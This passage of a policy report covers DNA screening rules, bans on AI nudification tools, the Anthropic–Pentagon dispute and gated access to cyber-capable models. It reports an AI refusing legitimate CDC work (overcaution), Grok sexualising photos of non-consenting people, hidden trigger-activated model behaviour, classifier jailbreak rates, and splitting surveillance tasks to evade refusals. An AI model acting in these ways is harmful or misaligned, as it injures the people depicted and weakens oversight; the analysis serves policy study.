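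The American policy is stricter than the 2024 framework it replaced. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the old framework relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, whereas NIST, a federal standards agency, now verifies the screeners. Screeners must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. Suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, which must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. NIST will also send test orders, so an official version of the 2024 experiment should become routine.

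The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that nothing requires a DNA supplier to screen orders from privately funded customers. A firm that serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut those that do. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address this gap, but Congress has passed neither.

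Many of the companies concerned want such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents a June 2026 open letter asking for one, signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Their interests help explain the support. Large manufacturers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and an AI company may prefer checks on DNA to limits on its models. But companies that already pay for screening also have a fair complaint about rivals that don't.

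A screening law covering the whole American market would also affect foreign suppliers, who would have to screen orders to keep their American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30–40% of worldwide synthetic DNA purchases. China has no national screening rule, although two of its main suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the industry consortium.

### Coverage, detection and stability

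| | Funding bans on dangerous research | Select agent rules | American DNA screening policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Recipients of federal money | Anyone in the country who holds a listed agent, with some exemptions | Federal grantees and their suppliers |
| What sets off the rule | The expected result of an experiment | An organism or toxin on a list | A purchase of DNA or a machine that makes it |
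| How breaches come to light | Scientists' declarations and agency reviews | Inspections, stock records and reports of losses | Automated checks, reports to the FBI and test orders |
| Stability | Five sets of rules since 2014 | One system, based on statute, since 2003 | Voluntary until 2024, then replaced after two years |

The select agent rules cover much of the private research that funding bans miss. In 2024, 17% of registered organizations were commercial and 5% were private nonprofits. But only three kinds of experiment need special approval, such as making certain agents resistant to drugs. Making a listed virus spread more easily is not one of them. MERS, one of the three viruses in the 2014 pause, is not on the select agent list. A company without federal funding could therefore do work that the 2026 policy bars from federal funding. It would have to describe the work to the Select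 Agent Program only if the virus is listed.

Detection works best among registered laboratories because inspectors visit them, but someone else has to find the rest. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas. According to Atanda's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (2026), border officers can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it.

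DNA screening can detect an attempt before anyone has the material, which neither of the other systems does well. Its success depends on whether suppliers share what they learn. By 2030, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order. A buyer who tries one supplier at random then has a 28% chance of success. If refusals stay private and the buyer can try five suppliers, the chance rises to about 81%. If the first refusal leads to a prompt investigation, the chance stays close to 28%. The new policy's reporting duty may therefore help more than another improvement in the screening software.

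The select agent system has been more stable than the 2024 framework for screening DNA orders, mostly because it has a stronger legal basis. Congress wrote the select agent system into statute, and no president has replaced it. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them on time, despite a 43-day lapse in government funding. The screening framework rested on executive policy. Its first stage was due to begin on April 26, 2025, and nine days later the president ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the replacement took 18 months.

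### The cost to ordinary research

Controls on pathogens have made research on them more expensive. Dias and colleagues, in a 2010 paper in PNAS, compared American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the post-2001 laws. The number of papers and researchers grew, as did federal spending, so the rules did not drive scientists out of the field. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research money. Some of that increase may reflect the surge in funding and the expense of secure buildings, which many laboratories would have needed anyway.

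The Select Agent Program involves considerable paperwork. In 2024 it had to review and approve 960 changes to registrations, more than half of which were edits to a description of planned work. One organization that applied in 2019 did not receive its registration until 2024. Since 2015, 105 organizations have withdrawn, though the three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. The 2010 executive order that created Tier 1 acknowledged that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research.

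These costs fall on a few hundred institutions that work with the most dangerous organisms. DNA screening affects many more customers, but most of them barely notice it because software clears their orders. The expense comes from human review of false alarms, and Epstein and colleagues note that falling DNA prices leave suppliers less money for it. Free screening software now helps smaller firms. After a false alarm, a legitimate scientist usually has to explain the order and wait a while, whereas the 2025 funding suspension stopped whole tuberculosis projects.

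## What happens when the law bans an AI tool and not only its misuse?

Some laws on AI-made sexual images punish people who make or share them, and since 2026 others have banned the software that produces them. The software bans are too recent to have been tested much in court, but regulators, city lawyers and campaigners were pressing suppliers before the bans took effect. That pressure led one large company to change its product within weeks and closed some small websites, but it has had much less effect on models that people run on their own computers.

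Nudification software takes a photo of a clothed person and generates a realistic picture of them naked. In 2019 an app called DeepNude offered this for $50. Its maker withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies kept circulating. Websites and phone apps now let people with no technical skill do the same thing.

### Punishing people who make or share the images

The main American law is the Take It Down Act, which the president signed on May 19, 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone, real or synthetic, without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child.

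Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such an image, and any copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement and wrote to more than a dozen companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, the week before it took effect (FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026)).

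The Act does not apply to someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it, because they have not published anything. In Minnesota, one man had used AI to make fake nudes of 80 women, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026). Nobody found evidence that he had shared the pictures, so he had apparently broken no law. Three of the women then campaigned for a state ban on nudification software.

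Britain closed the same gap by widening its law on conduct. In 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government brought the offence into force only in February 2026, after the Grok scandal described below (Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026)).

AI-made images of child abuse were already illegal in Britain. In 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included turning ordinary photos of real children into abuse images with AI software and selling them. Prosecutors could convict him without a ban on the software, but only after the police had found him.

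### Four bans on tools

| Rule | What it forbids | What protects general image tools | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on nudification tools | Making, adapting or supplying one | A "reasonable person" test and a defence for taking all reasonable steps | In force since June 29, 2026 |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Making, adapting, supplying or possessing one | The tool must be made or adapted for that use | Passed, but not in force in late July 2026 |
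| Amendment to the EU AI Act | Supplying a system meant for either kind of image, or one without adequate safeguards, and using any system to make them | Reasonable and adequate safeguards | In application since December 2, 2026 |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Letting a user nudify a picture, or doing it for them | An exemption for tools that need the user's technical skill | In force from August 1, on hold since October 2, 2026 |

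These laws need a careful definition because a general image model can usually draw a naked body whether or not its maker wants it to. The two British offences, both in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, depend on the tool's purpose. The nudification offence applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that someone made or supplied the tool to generate intimate images. The supplier can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. The maximum sentence is three years.

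*Crime and Policing Act 2026* puts the offence on child abuse images in a separate section. The offence carries up to five years in prison and, unlike the nudification offence, covers possession. It will not criminalise AI developers, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). It targets offenders who train an off-the-shelf model further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and who often sell the result.

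The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to the AI Act, one on non-consensual intimate images and one on child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks them if its system is intended to make such images, or if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without "significant technical modification". The regulation suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. For a general image system, the bans amount to a duty to take precautions. In terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, this should block far fewer legitimate uses than a ban on every system that could draw a nude.

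The European Commission's original proposal left the AI Act's list of prohibited practices unchanged, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. Members of the European Parliament and several governments pressed for new bans, and negotiators agreed on them in May 2026. There is little to say about enforcement because the bans are so new. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover them, according to Latvia's central bank.

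The Minnesota Legislature's *H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website or program from letting a user add a realistic intimate body part to a picture of an identifiable person. A company is liable even if it tried to prevent this. The exemption for technical skill, which presumably protects ordinary photo editors, requires a human to apply substantial skill and judgement in shaping the image, so typing a short request would hardly qualify. The state can claim up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims can sue.

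### How quickly Grok changed

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. From late December 2025, X users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis in photos that other people had posted, and Grok published the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated these figures from a sample. It counted pictures of people in swimwear, so many of the images would not fall under the new tool bans.

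On January 9, 2026, X restricted Grok's image generation on its network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12. On January 14, about two and a half weeks after the surge began, X said that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The European ban that the scandal prompted began to apply ten and a half months later.

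The promise was only partly kept at first, and public pressure had mostly affected what Grok posted publicly. When Reuters reporters asked Grok to sexualise photos of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented, it complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) later that month. Rival chatbots refused similar requests.

Because xAI runs the model on its own machines, it could change Grok for everyone at once, and it can also trace misuse. In July it began suing users who it says got around its blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). xAI is also an unusually easy target because it has a single public product, a famous owner and several governments threatening to shut it out.

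### Minnesota's ban in court

Minnesota's legislators passed their ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued in the last week of July and lost its first requests to block the law. In the judge's view, a company truly afraid of irreparable harm would have acted sooner (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). On October 2, a federal appeals court issued a one-sentence order, without giving reasons, that put the law on hold while xAI appeals (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Neither court has decided whether the ban violates the right to free speech.

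The law changed Grok in Minnesota during its two months in force, before the judge's September ruling, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. The threat of a penalty was enough to make xAI, a large company, act before the state had won anything in court. But because xAI suspended features for users in the state, some people probably lost lawful uses as well.

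xAI's main complaint is that the law covers too much. It has no exception for people who agreed to the image or even made it of themselves, and no safe harbour for companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse (Fortune (2026)). Minnesota's definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh and the breast, without distinguishing men from women. xAI says the ban could therefore catch pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. By its calculation, a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot.

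The state replied that most applications of the law are constitutional, that xAI effectively concedes this, and that a few doubtful cases don't justify blocking the whole law. A court may agree, but legislators could fix most of these problems without giving up the ban. The European version covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, lists a narrower set of body parts, and allows images the person has explicitly consented to. It also gives suppliers credit for adequate safeguards.

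American law on images of child abuse is harder to extend to tools. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on child pornography made without real children, although obscene images remain illegal. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge against a man accused of using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children, ruling that the Constitution protects possession of obscene material at home. Charges of producing the images and sending them to a minor went ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal. If the ruling stands, a British-style ban on possessing the software would face a serious challenge in the United States.

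Laws on conduct raise free speech problems too. The Take It Down Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, so a cautious platform has good reason to delete an image before checking whether it is lawful. Digital rights groups warned that people could use false requests to remove satire, journalism or consensual pornography.

### Letting testers try to break the rule

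A developer can't show that a model refuses to make child abuse images without asking it to make some. If the model produces one, the tester may have committed a crime. Britain's new Act lets the government authorise organisations to possess child abuse image generators for purposes such as testing. Police, intelligence agencies and people working for Ofcom also have defences, and anyone has a defence if they can prove they were trying to prevent crime.

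Under the European regulation, the ban on child abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) where national law provides a defence. Minnesota's statute has no exception for testing. An employee testing a company's own program may not count as a "user", but an outside researcher might.

### Websites that close and others that stay open

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites that had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The city had no ban on the tools to rely on, so it used California's law on unfair business practices along with laws against deepfake pornography and child abuse images. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer reachable from California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites.

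A month later the publication Indicator examined 85 nudification sites and found that together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. There were plenty of sites besides San Francisco's 16, which had averaged about 33 million visits a month. The two figures do not show that traffic fell, because one visitor can make several visits and the lists differ. Of the 85 sites, 62 relied on Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, which suggests that pressure on a few suppliers could reach most of the market. Texas and California have passed laws aimed at operators of these tools, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. California's law also makes it riskier for other companies to keep serving such a site after being notified.

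App stores can also restrict these tools. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could undress people in photos. Apple then removed 28 and Google suspended several. Both companies already had rules against such apps but had not enforced them properly. Some of the apps were general image or face-swapping tools, which their makers could return to the store after adding a filter.

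Rep. Drew Roach, the only Minnesota legislator to vote against the ban, argued that it did not address the root cause. Closing websites won't stop a determined person, but the man with 80 victims used an online service that did all the work for him. Making such services harder to access could matter a great deal if most offenders are like him, though no published figures show how many give up when a site closes.

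### Models that people run themselves

Offenders who use open-weight image models don't need a website. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable models in 2025 that could reproduce a particular person's likeness, and 96% of those people were women. Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times. Training one takes about 20 photos and a good home computer. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the largest site sharing these models, Civitai, banned the likenesses of real people. Users then moved more than 5,000 of the models to another site, Hugging Face.

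The pattern is similar for child abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds this material online, identified 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025. The UK government puts the increase at 26,385%, which implies 13 videos the year before. The charity also found a web page linking to models trained on the likenesses of 128 named victims. These counts include only what its analysts saw, but better searching alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise.

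The European ban is weakest against this kind of use. It covers AI systems, and the AI Act does not count a model without an interface as a system. When someone gets around an open release's safeguards, the supplier only has to take corrective steps that are reasonable for a product it has already given away. Minnesota's law applies to whoever "owns or controls" the software, which may include a developer who published it long ago, but a court would have to decide.

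Britain's possession offence applies to a model on a home computer. It should help police who have seized a suspect's machine and found the model but no images, though they would still need a reason to search it. The same Act lets border officers who reasonably suspect travellers of carrying abuse images make them unlock their phones for a scan, but the scan detects only images already in a police database. It would find neither the model nor a picture the owner had just made with it.

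## Can an AI company stop a government from using its model in a forbidden way?

A company can refuse to sell its model to a government, but it has little control over how the government uses the model after getting it. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for two purposes. The department excluded Anthropic as a security risk, and courts have split over whether that was legal. Other AI companies accepted the department's terms.

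Governments usually enforce the limits on their own conduct, often badly, as San Francisco did with its ban on police facial recognition. A supplier might do better because it is an outsider with its own reasons to object.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave other customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But its usage policy for the defence department always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

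Anthropic publicly described the limits as applying to "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". Neither this wording nor the contract's covers spying on foreigners or watching one American under a warrant. The public wording on weapons seems narrower than the contract's, since a drone that picks its own target but waits for a person's approval is not fully autonomous.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the surveillance limit by telling the department that AI makes possible a kind of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and browsing from data brokers without a warrant. No agency has enough analysts to read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic's testing had convinced it that Claude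 was not yet reliable enough to operate them safely, and a mistake could kill people.

### What the government demanded and did

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts |
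| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in two courts |
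| March 26 | A federal judge in California blocks the government's measures, except the designation under the second law |
| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend that designation |
| August 27 | The California judge rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The Washington court rules for the department, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

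Hegseth had also warned that he might do the opposite and use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to declare Anthropic essential and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing business with Anthropic, but the order had already alarmed customers. More than 100 companies contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a government contract. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

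### The government's argument

The government mainly argues that elected officials, rather than Anthropic's managers, should decide how it uses AI. Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and voters can remove the president who commands the armed forces. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions to the law, military policy would depend partly on which company won a contract.

The Pentagon denied wanting to use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic's limits could still have been a problem for the department, because a contract clause creates arguments about what it covers, and the department did not want to have them with a vendor during a war. A missile defence crew, for example, might not have time to get an exception. Under Secretary Emil Michael,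 who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one.

The department also doubted that Anthropic would stay out of operations. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the exclusion, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

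Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, put the point more moderately. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of critical software reserving control over lawful military uses.

These are good reasons for the department to choose another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move it to a competitor. The same reasons are weaker grounds for telling civilian agencies to stop using Claude, or for telling an aircraft parts maker that it could not use Claude for its accounts.

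### What the company could see and control

A supplier can enforce a limit in several ways, depending on who runs the model. Claude's commercial version has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, including refusing some requests. Separate software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy.

Little of this let Anthropic enforce its usage policy on the department's systems. Anthropic handed the model to the department or a contractor and had no access to it afterwards, so it could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The monitoring software in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, scored prompts for risk but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described the usage policy as "a purely contractual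 limit".

Anthropic's inability to enforce its own ban was therefore its best evidence that it was harmless. If an analyst had used Claude to profile thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor, a whistleblower or a newspaper. The closest it is known to have come to checking on a use was asking the contractor about the operation abroad, and the government treated that question as evidence of a threat.

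Trained refusals work without the supplier monitoring use, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Refusals can also miss surveillance, because an agency can split the work into small jobs that look like ordinary office work, such as matching two lists of addresses or summarising one person's messages. A model asked to rank targets also can't determine whether a person will check the list before anyone fires.

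The department tests each new version before using it, so it can reject a model that refuses too much. A supplier that wants to withdraw can decline to provide the next version, but the installed one will still run. Standard federal contracts also require a supplier to keep working until a dispute is settled, and a breach would be hard to prove because the evidence would be classified.

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. In March Michael said that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Once the evidence showed that it could not, the government argued instead that the company could secretly train unwanted behaviour into a later version. This concern is reasonable, because Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model can hide a trained behaviour until a trigger appears, and that standard safety training may fail to remove it.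 But the same risk applies to any company's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems, so the only remaining difference was how much the government trusted Anthropic.

### Why two courts disagreed

The rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The California case concerned a military procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a system. Judge Lin held that this definition covers covert attacks, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, though the law required him to.

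The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read this law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On that reading, the company's motives don't matter. Anthropic shapes each version of Claude through training, and the majority thought the department could not be expected to use old versions forever. It held that Hegseth could break with the company completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

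Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something subversive and deceptive, because the same sentence of the law lists acts such as sabotage. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and being officially labeled a security threat. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), a Lawfare essay, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

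The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and the difference in wording does not explain that disagreement. Judge Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed to Hegseth's post accusing the company of "arrogance" and to an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. The Washington majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but held that the department acted because the company refused a contract term. The evidence of anger is hard to dismiss, but the department did move against Anthropic only after it refused.

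In late 2026 the department may still exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but the California ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

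The exclusion has also been incomplete. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills.

### What rival companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the president's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions about people.

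The contract excerpt OpenAI published was looser than that summary. It barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the department could loosen the limit by changing its policy. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

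In one respect OpenAI has more control than Anthropic had. It said it would run the model in the cloud with its own safety software and keep staff with security clearances involved, so it may notice a forbidden use that Anthropic would have missed. Yet the Washington ruling makes this control legally risky, because a supplier that can block a request can deny the department use of the product. The department could use that argument against OpenAI if it stopped trusting the company.

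Google reportedly signed a similar classified agreement in April. It allows use for any lawful government purpose. It says the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

The department could therefore still get AI after Anthropic's refusal, much as police could still run face searches after the refusals by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft in 2020. Anthropic's refusal may have led rivals to ask for written limits, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company. But the industry now has a reason to keep quiet. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what might count as a supply chain risk. A supplier's limit would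 be much stronger if all the leading companies insisted on it, since the department would then have no substitute.

### The rules the government sets for itself

If suppliers can't enforce limits on government use of AI, those limits have to come from the government's own rules. The White House budget office governs most civilian government use of AI through memoranda to agencies. President Biden's 2024 memorandum set minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's safety or rights. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21. Agencies must still test "high-impact" systems before using them, monitor them, keep human oversight and offer people a way to appeal, but they no longer have to let people opt out of AI decisions where practicable.

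An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards for a particular system by explaining in writing why following it would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, which covers most of what Anthropic and the department disputed. A December 2025 memorandum required agencies to demand "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from suppliers of language models, but it did not add limits on how agencies use the models.

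The Defense Department's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them. The 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive those reviews for urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the directive at any time.

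| Limit | Who can waive or change it | Can an outsider sue over a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's contract terms | The supplier, or both parties together | Generally no |
| Budget office memorandum on AI | An agency's chief AI officer for one system, or the budget office for all | The memorandum gives no right to sue |
| Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary for the reviews, or the department for the whole rule | The directive gives no right to sue |
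| Constitution and surveillance laws | Congress can change the laws, but not the Constitution by itself | Yes, if they can show that the government watched them |

Like the executive order on spyware, the memorandum and the directive depend on the administration they bind. The last row of the table is stronger on paper but hard to enforce, because people who suspect secret surveillance rarely have proof of it. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a foreign intelligence programme because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages.

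Congress could write either of Anthropic's two limits into law. A statute would bind the department whichever company supplied the model, and it would address the government's complaint that unelected executives were making the rules. Someone with access to classified systems, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, would still need to check compliance.

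## Can access to dangerous frontier capabilities be limited to approved users?

A company that runs its own AI model can keep most people from using its most dangerous abilities, but some outsiders gain access anyway, and rivals may match the model within months. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both limited their strongest hacking tools to vetted customers. An unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's model on the day the company announced it.

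Anthropic could not see or block what the Defense Department did with Claude, because it had given the department the model. Most other customers send their requests to servers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs, so Anthropic can check both the customer and the request.

### From application to removal

Anthropic and OpenAI both start by checking who the applicant is. An individual who applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* shows a passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside firm, Persona, verifies each business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable.

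A genuine passport is little evidence of its owner's intentions, so applicants also describe their work and, for riskier access, prove that they do it. For example, a small security-testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference.

Approval then loosens the model's safeguards by an amount that depends on the customer's tier. These safeguards include the refusals the model learns in training and programs called classifiers, which scan what the user asks and what the model answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested such programs on 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get weapons information out of Claude. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing 0.38 percentage points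 more of ordinary users' requests. They therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, roughly 250 times the rate at which they blocked innocent requests. The same ratio was about three for the AI-text detector discussed earlier.

Cybersecurity requests are harder to filter than weapons questions because a defender and an attacker may ask a model to find the same flaw. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models therefore block most cyber work, and it is still trying to block fewer programmers by mistake.

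Loosening safeguards can greatly increase how often a model responds to sensitive requests. In OpenAI's tests, the model for its top tier, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The version for OpenAI's lower tier responded to only 2% even though it lacked the outer layer of filters, so training probably accounts for most of its refusals.

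The companies keep monitoring customers after approving them. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it store their data so that staff can review requests flagged by its software. It exempts some organisations that use the models only internally, and it plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage that they control. These arrangements help customers with confidential work but may make misuse harder for Anthropic to spot.

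Removing access is the simplest step. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its software also enforces some limits automatically. If an organisation exceeds its number of approved users, everyone there loses the special access until it is back within the limit.

### Who qualifies for the hacking tools

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to between 40 and 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. OpenAI, which had opened its own programme in February, planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*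 (2026).

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, most of them suppliers of critical infrastructure. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a Financial Times report that the new organisations included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The same month Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved customers.

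According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, Anthropic describes the latest pair, released in November, as one underlying model, with filters on Fable that Mythos lacks. The public can therefore already use the model that Anthropic considers dangerous, and only the filters block its riskier abilities.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two.

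| Tier | Who can apply | Work it supports | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit for organisations |
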